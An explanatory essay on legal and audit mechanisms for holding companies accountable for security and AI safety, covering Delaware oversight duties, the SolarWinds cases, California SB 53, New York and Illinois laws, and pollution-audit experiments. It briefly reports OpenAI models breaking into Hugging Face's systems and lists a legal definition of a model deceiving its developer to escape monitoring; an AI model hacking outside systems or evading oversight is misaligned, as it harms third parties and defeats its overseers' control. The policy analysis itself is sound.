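Shareholders can sue directors for ignoring a serious risk. Directors' duty to monitor such risks comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 case in Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings.

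Shareholders usually lose these cases because they have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a case go ahead over an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company had food-safety manuals and occasional government inspections, but its board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety.

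Shareholders of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers, sued over the board's oversight of cybersecurity. They alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity once in more than two years before the attack became public. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022. The board had assigned oversight to two committees, one of which had received a briefing, and the judge thought that poor oversight of this kind did not amount to bad faith.

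The duty therefore gives directors a stronger reason to create a committee than to make sure it does anything. Judges in employment cases similarly accepted the mere existence of a complaint procedure. The duty is also poorly suited to AI safety because shareholders sue on the company's behalf for the company's losses, so harm to people outside the company counts only if the company has to pay for it.

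### Paying insiders to report false claims

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover three times its losses from a contractor that lied to get paid. An employee who knows about the lie can start the case and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money. In 2021 the Justice Department began using the law against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity.

The defence contractor MORSECORP settled such a case for $4.6 million in March 2025. Contractors had to score themselves against a federal security standard on a scale from −203 to 110, and MORSECORP had reported 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The whistleblower received $851,000.

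Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a case brought by Brian Markus, its former head of cybersecurity. Markus received $2.61 million. The company's customers could not easily have discovered the problem, but some of its employees knew about it.

This law suits compliance-driven security unusually well because it pays the person best placed to check a form against the computers it describes. But it works only where the government is a customer. It also punishes false statements about security rather than poor security, so a contractor that honestly reports a terrible score has not broken this law, although the contractor may lose the contract.

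### The case against SolarWinds

The SolarWinds attack also led to the most important American case about a company's statements on its own security. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' program for monitoring computer networks. The update went to thousands of customers before SolarWinds discovered the code in December 2020.

*SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds kept on its website before and after it went public in 2018. The statement described the company's password rules, limits on who could use which systems, methods for developing secure software, and use of a federal security framework. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. This was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against an individual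 security chief.

The SEC compared the statement with internal messages. In 2018 an engineer had warned that the remote access setup was "not very secure" and that an intruder could do almost anything before the company noticed. Brown himself had described access to critical systems as inappropriate in presentations. In November 2020 a security manager wrote that SolarWinds was "so far from being a security minded company". In its complaint, the SEC also mentioned a server with the password "solarwinds123".

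Security employees are supposed to write down what is wrong, and some exaggerate to get a bigger budget, so even a well-protected company would probably have a few messages that look as damning as these. If such messages become evidence of fraud, employees may stop writing them.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He ruled that the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts contained only "corporate puffery", praise too vague for an investor to rely on. He rejected the SEC's attempt to apply a law on accounting controls to cybersecurity, because that law concerns financial transactions. He also found that two security incidents SolarWinds had misclassified did not show that its system for reporting problems to managers was deficient.

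The judge let the claims about the Security Statement proceed because the SEC had plausibly alleged that SolarWinds's passwords and access controls were very different from those the statement described. Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* adds that he also found enough in the complaint to support an accusation of intent or recklessness against Brown. At this stage, he was judging whether the allegations would amount to fraud if true.

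The SEC's case then weakened. According to Tannenbaum and colleagues, the SEC acknowledged in 2025 that SolarWinds had used the federal framework, assigned access by role, enforced password complexity and tested its software. The two sides announced a settlement in principle that July but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case permanently, and SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases.

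The case ended without a trial, so the outcome does not establish that the Security Statement was accurate. A company can have a system for assigning access by role and still give many people too much access. The SEC's priorities had also changed under a new administration. But the SEC's concessions make its original accusation look overstated.

The 2024 ruling may matter more than the dismissal. A company that publishes a specific password rule and breaks it risks a fraud case, while one that only makes general claims about its commitment to security probably doesn't. Customers therefore have reason to trust specific statements more than vague ones, although the legal risk also gives a company's lawyers a reason to delete the specific ones.

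### What the AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for large AI developers. They apply most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the safety duties in its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

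| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Regulator can fine from August 2026 |
| What developers publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries where these help reduce risk |
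| Minimum standard for the content | Ten topics, but no required level of safety | Ten topics "in detail", but no required level of safety | Ten topics, but no required level of safety | Four named risks, but the company sets the acceptable level |
| Who checks | Attorney general | New office in the state's financial regulator | Auditor hired by the developer | European Commission's AI Office |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
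| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to describe in a framework how it "approaches" subjects such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting its models from theft. A developer could write that it decides these matters case by case, which would leave it little to violate. A developer that has made a firmer promise can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

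The law has some force once a company's framework says something specific. A company violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. The Midas Project relied on this duty when it accused OpenAI of a violation over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that the companies the law covers were "basically already doing these things". If she is right, the law mainly makes it harder for them to stop. That helps when a company is under competitive pressure to cut corners, but it won't strengthen a weak framework.

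The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses mostly the same wording as California's law but adds a regulatory office. Developers must register with the office and share its running costs. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can also make rules. This power could be the most important difference from California's law, because it may let the office decide how much detail is enough.

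Europe's code is the most demanding. Developers have to assess the risks of weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They send the AI Office their full framework and a report on each model. They also generally have to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. But developers still decide how much risk is acceptable.

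### An incident the law missed

SB 53 covers only some kinds of accident. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm, where "catastrophic" refers to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage;
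- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. California's first AI safety law did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

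California's law was partly the result of a compromise. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes to the bill that limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of their internal models confidential. New York's law has the same four definitions of a reportable incident, as did the Illinois bill when the state senate passed it. Both states require faster reports than California, but a shorter deadline doesn't help if a company has nothing it must report.

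### What a $1 million fine can do

A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest these penalties cover, earns $1 million in about 18 hours, and one with $20 billion earns it in about 26 minutes. Under the EU's rules, the second company could be fined up to $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

Suppose a company would lose $1 billion by delaying a model to follow its framework, and expects a 50% chance of paying the full $1 million fine if it breaks the framework. The expected fine is $500,000, so California would have to prove 2,000 separate violations for expected fines to equal the cost of the delay. At the original maximum of $10 million, it would still have to prove 200. New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Before the change, a first violation could have cost a developer $10 million and each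 later one $30 million.

How a court counts violations may matter more than the maximum fine for each one. Taiwan's fine for unverified scam ads worked on Meta because it applied to every ad. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation. The fine for a false statement in a framework would be trivial if the statement counted once, but a year's delay in correcting it could cost $365 million if it counted again for every day it stayed on the website.

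A violation could also cost a developer more than the fine. A ruling that it misled the public about its safety could help shareholders who sue, and Anthropic now has many more shareholders. The ruling could also embarrass the company with customers such as banks. These costs could be much higher than $1 million, but they depend on whether investors and customers care about the violation.

### Which employees the law protects

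California protects employees who report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, the federal government or a manager with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their directors about reports every quarter.

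These protections are strong, but the law gives them only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors lost their protection while the bill was going through the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says the late amendments weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

An older California law still protects other employees who report that their company has broken the law, so "illusion" is too strong. The gap is in protection for reporting dangers that are legal. If a company has followed its framework, a programmer on a product team who discovers that its model is alarmingly good at hacking may have no protection for telling the state.

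SB 53 also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, so it probably wouldn't have helped Tomek Korbak much, even if OpenAI did dismiss him over his contact with METR.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's final law left out whistleblower protection and outside audits. Illinois included both. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, whereas California lets employees bring their own retaliation cases and recover their lawyers' fees. An employee in Illinois might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

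### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been the most active enforcer. In January 2026 he ordered xAI to stop its chatbot producing sexual images of people without their consent. In February he told Reuters that he was building a programme to hold AI companies accountable (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September.

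OpenAI was sued on 15 November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on the accusation.

A state can sue a company for misleading the public without relying on SB 53. California's older consumer laws allow penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeal court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation. An AI developer may therefore face a larger total penalty under these laws than under SB 53, even though SB 53 allows a larger fine per violation.

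There appear to be no public penalties under SB 53 and no public EU fines under the AI Act's rules for these developers. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. It is too early to know whether any of these four laws makes AI safer, so the best evidence on how to design such laws comes from factories.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The state of Gujarat in western India requires factories in some polluting industries to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures air and water pollution and sends the results to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as a software company does for a SOC 2 report. The state tried to keep auditors and factories from becoming too close, for example by limiting how many years in a row an auditor could work for the same factory.

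Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Working with the regulator, they randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
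3. Engineers returned to some factories, without warning the auditors, and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant.

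Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from finding more honest people. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from those that had polluted the most. This is rare evidence that better audits changed companies' behavior as well as auditors' reports.

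The experiment introduced all its changes at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeated measurements or better pay. It also covered only one state for two years, and auditors and factories might eventually find new ways to cooperate.

### Inspections and self-regulation

In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied 409 companies in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection. They compared these with 409 similar companies that were eligible but not chosen.

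The inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the companies lost jobs or sales. Inspectors who see the machines and can impose fines apparently improve safety rather than just produce paperwork. However, the companies were fairly small and in industries where injuries are common enough to measure.

More inspections don't always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which they persuaded Gujarat's regulator to double its inspections at a random set of factories. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator was already using its local knowledge to inspect the worst polluters, and the extra random visits found fewer of them. Random inspections are harder to predict or influence, but a regulator that knows which sites are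 most dangerous may do better by targeting them.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined American factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding and reporting their own violations under a government programme that reduced penalties in return.

Factories were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with poor records were less likely to. Because the factories volunteered, this evidence is weaker than that from the experiments, but it suggests self-regulation works best when it supplements government inspections. The Justice Department's offer of leniency without a monitor may therefore work well for companies that other regulators already inspect, and badly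 for those with the worst histories.

### Applying this to software and AI

The Gujarat system would be fairly easy to copy for SOC 2 reports. Software companies could pay into a fund run by the accountants' professional body, which would assign auditors at random and have other auditors repeat a fifth of the tests. The repeated tests are important because they can make leniency unprofitable. If an honest report gives an auditor a 50% chance of losing a client worth $200,000 a year, going easy on the client is worth $100,000 a year. If there is a 20% chance that someone will repeat the tests, and a dishonest auditor would then lose $1 million of business, the average loss from going easy is $200,000, which exceeds the gain.

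Security is harder to measure than chimney smoke because two skilled testers may find different flaws in the same program, while two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. A regulator could check examiners by planting known flaws in a test system and seeing which ones they report, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their fake shop. The EU already requires its most important banks to have specialists simulate a real attack on their live systems at least every three years. These simulations test the protection itself, though nobody has shown how much they reduce breaches.

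Illinois adopted only part of the Gujarat design. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that developers must hire an independent auditor from 2028. Cooley (2026), another law firm, compares this with the audits the EU requires of large online platforms, which also pay their own auditors. The senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* barred the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and barred the developer from tying payment to the results. But it let the developer choose the auditor and did not require anyone to repeat the auditor's work.

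Those restrictions would stop a developer from paying an auditor a bonus for a good report, but not from hiring someone else after a bad one. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, which is an improvement on California's law, although the state may see only a redacted version of the auditor's report.

Random assignment may be impractical for AI because there are few developers and perhaps even fewer qualified auditors. Changing the auditor every year would also waste what the last one had learned about a complicated system. Having another body repeat some of the auditor's tests looks more promising. A body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which already tests OpenAI's models, could do this, and an auditor who expected the institute to check its work would have good reason to be careful.

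### Whose standard the auditor applies

Even an honest audit can only compare a company with a standard. In Gujarat, the government had set the pollution limit. If factories had been allowed to set their own limits, an honest auditor might have reported that they all complied, and the air would have been just as dirty.

Under the Illinois law, an auditor has to report whether a developer substantially complied with the law and its own framework, and suggest improvements to how the developer ensures compliance. The law's main weakness is that the senate's text did not require the auditor to judge whether the framework was good enough. A developer with weak promises could get a cleaner report than one that narrowly missed ambitious promises, and customers might conclude that the first was safer.

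Legislators let companies write the rules because fixed standards age quickly, as the tax agency's password rules did, and AI changes much faster than passwords. A law that had listed the best safety tests of 2023 would now require developers to spend time on tests that almost every model passes. Even the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations could become outdated if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. SB 53 therefore requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, though they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

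An agency with the power to update rules can act faster than a legislature. New York's financial regulator issued cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers in 2017, tightened them in 2023, and used them to fine PayPal $2 million in 2025. The regulator could do something similar for AI if its new office can hire people who understand the models and resist pressure from the companies that pay for it.

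A law can also require developers to set precise limits without choosing the limits for them. It could make each developer say in advance what the test is, which result would stop a release, and who decides whether the model has passed. A developer could still pick a weak limit, as xAI did for dishonesty, but anyone could see that it was weak, and an auditor could check whether the developer had kept to it.
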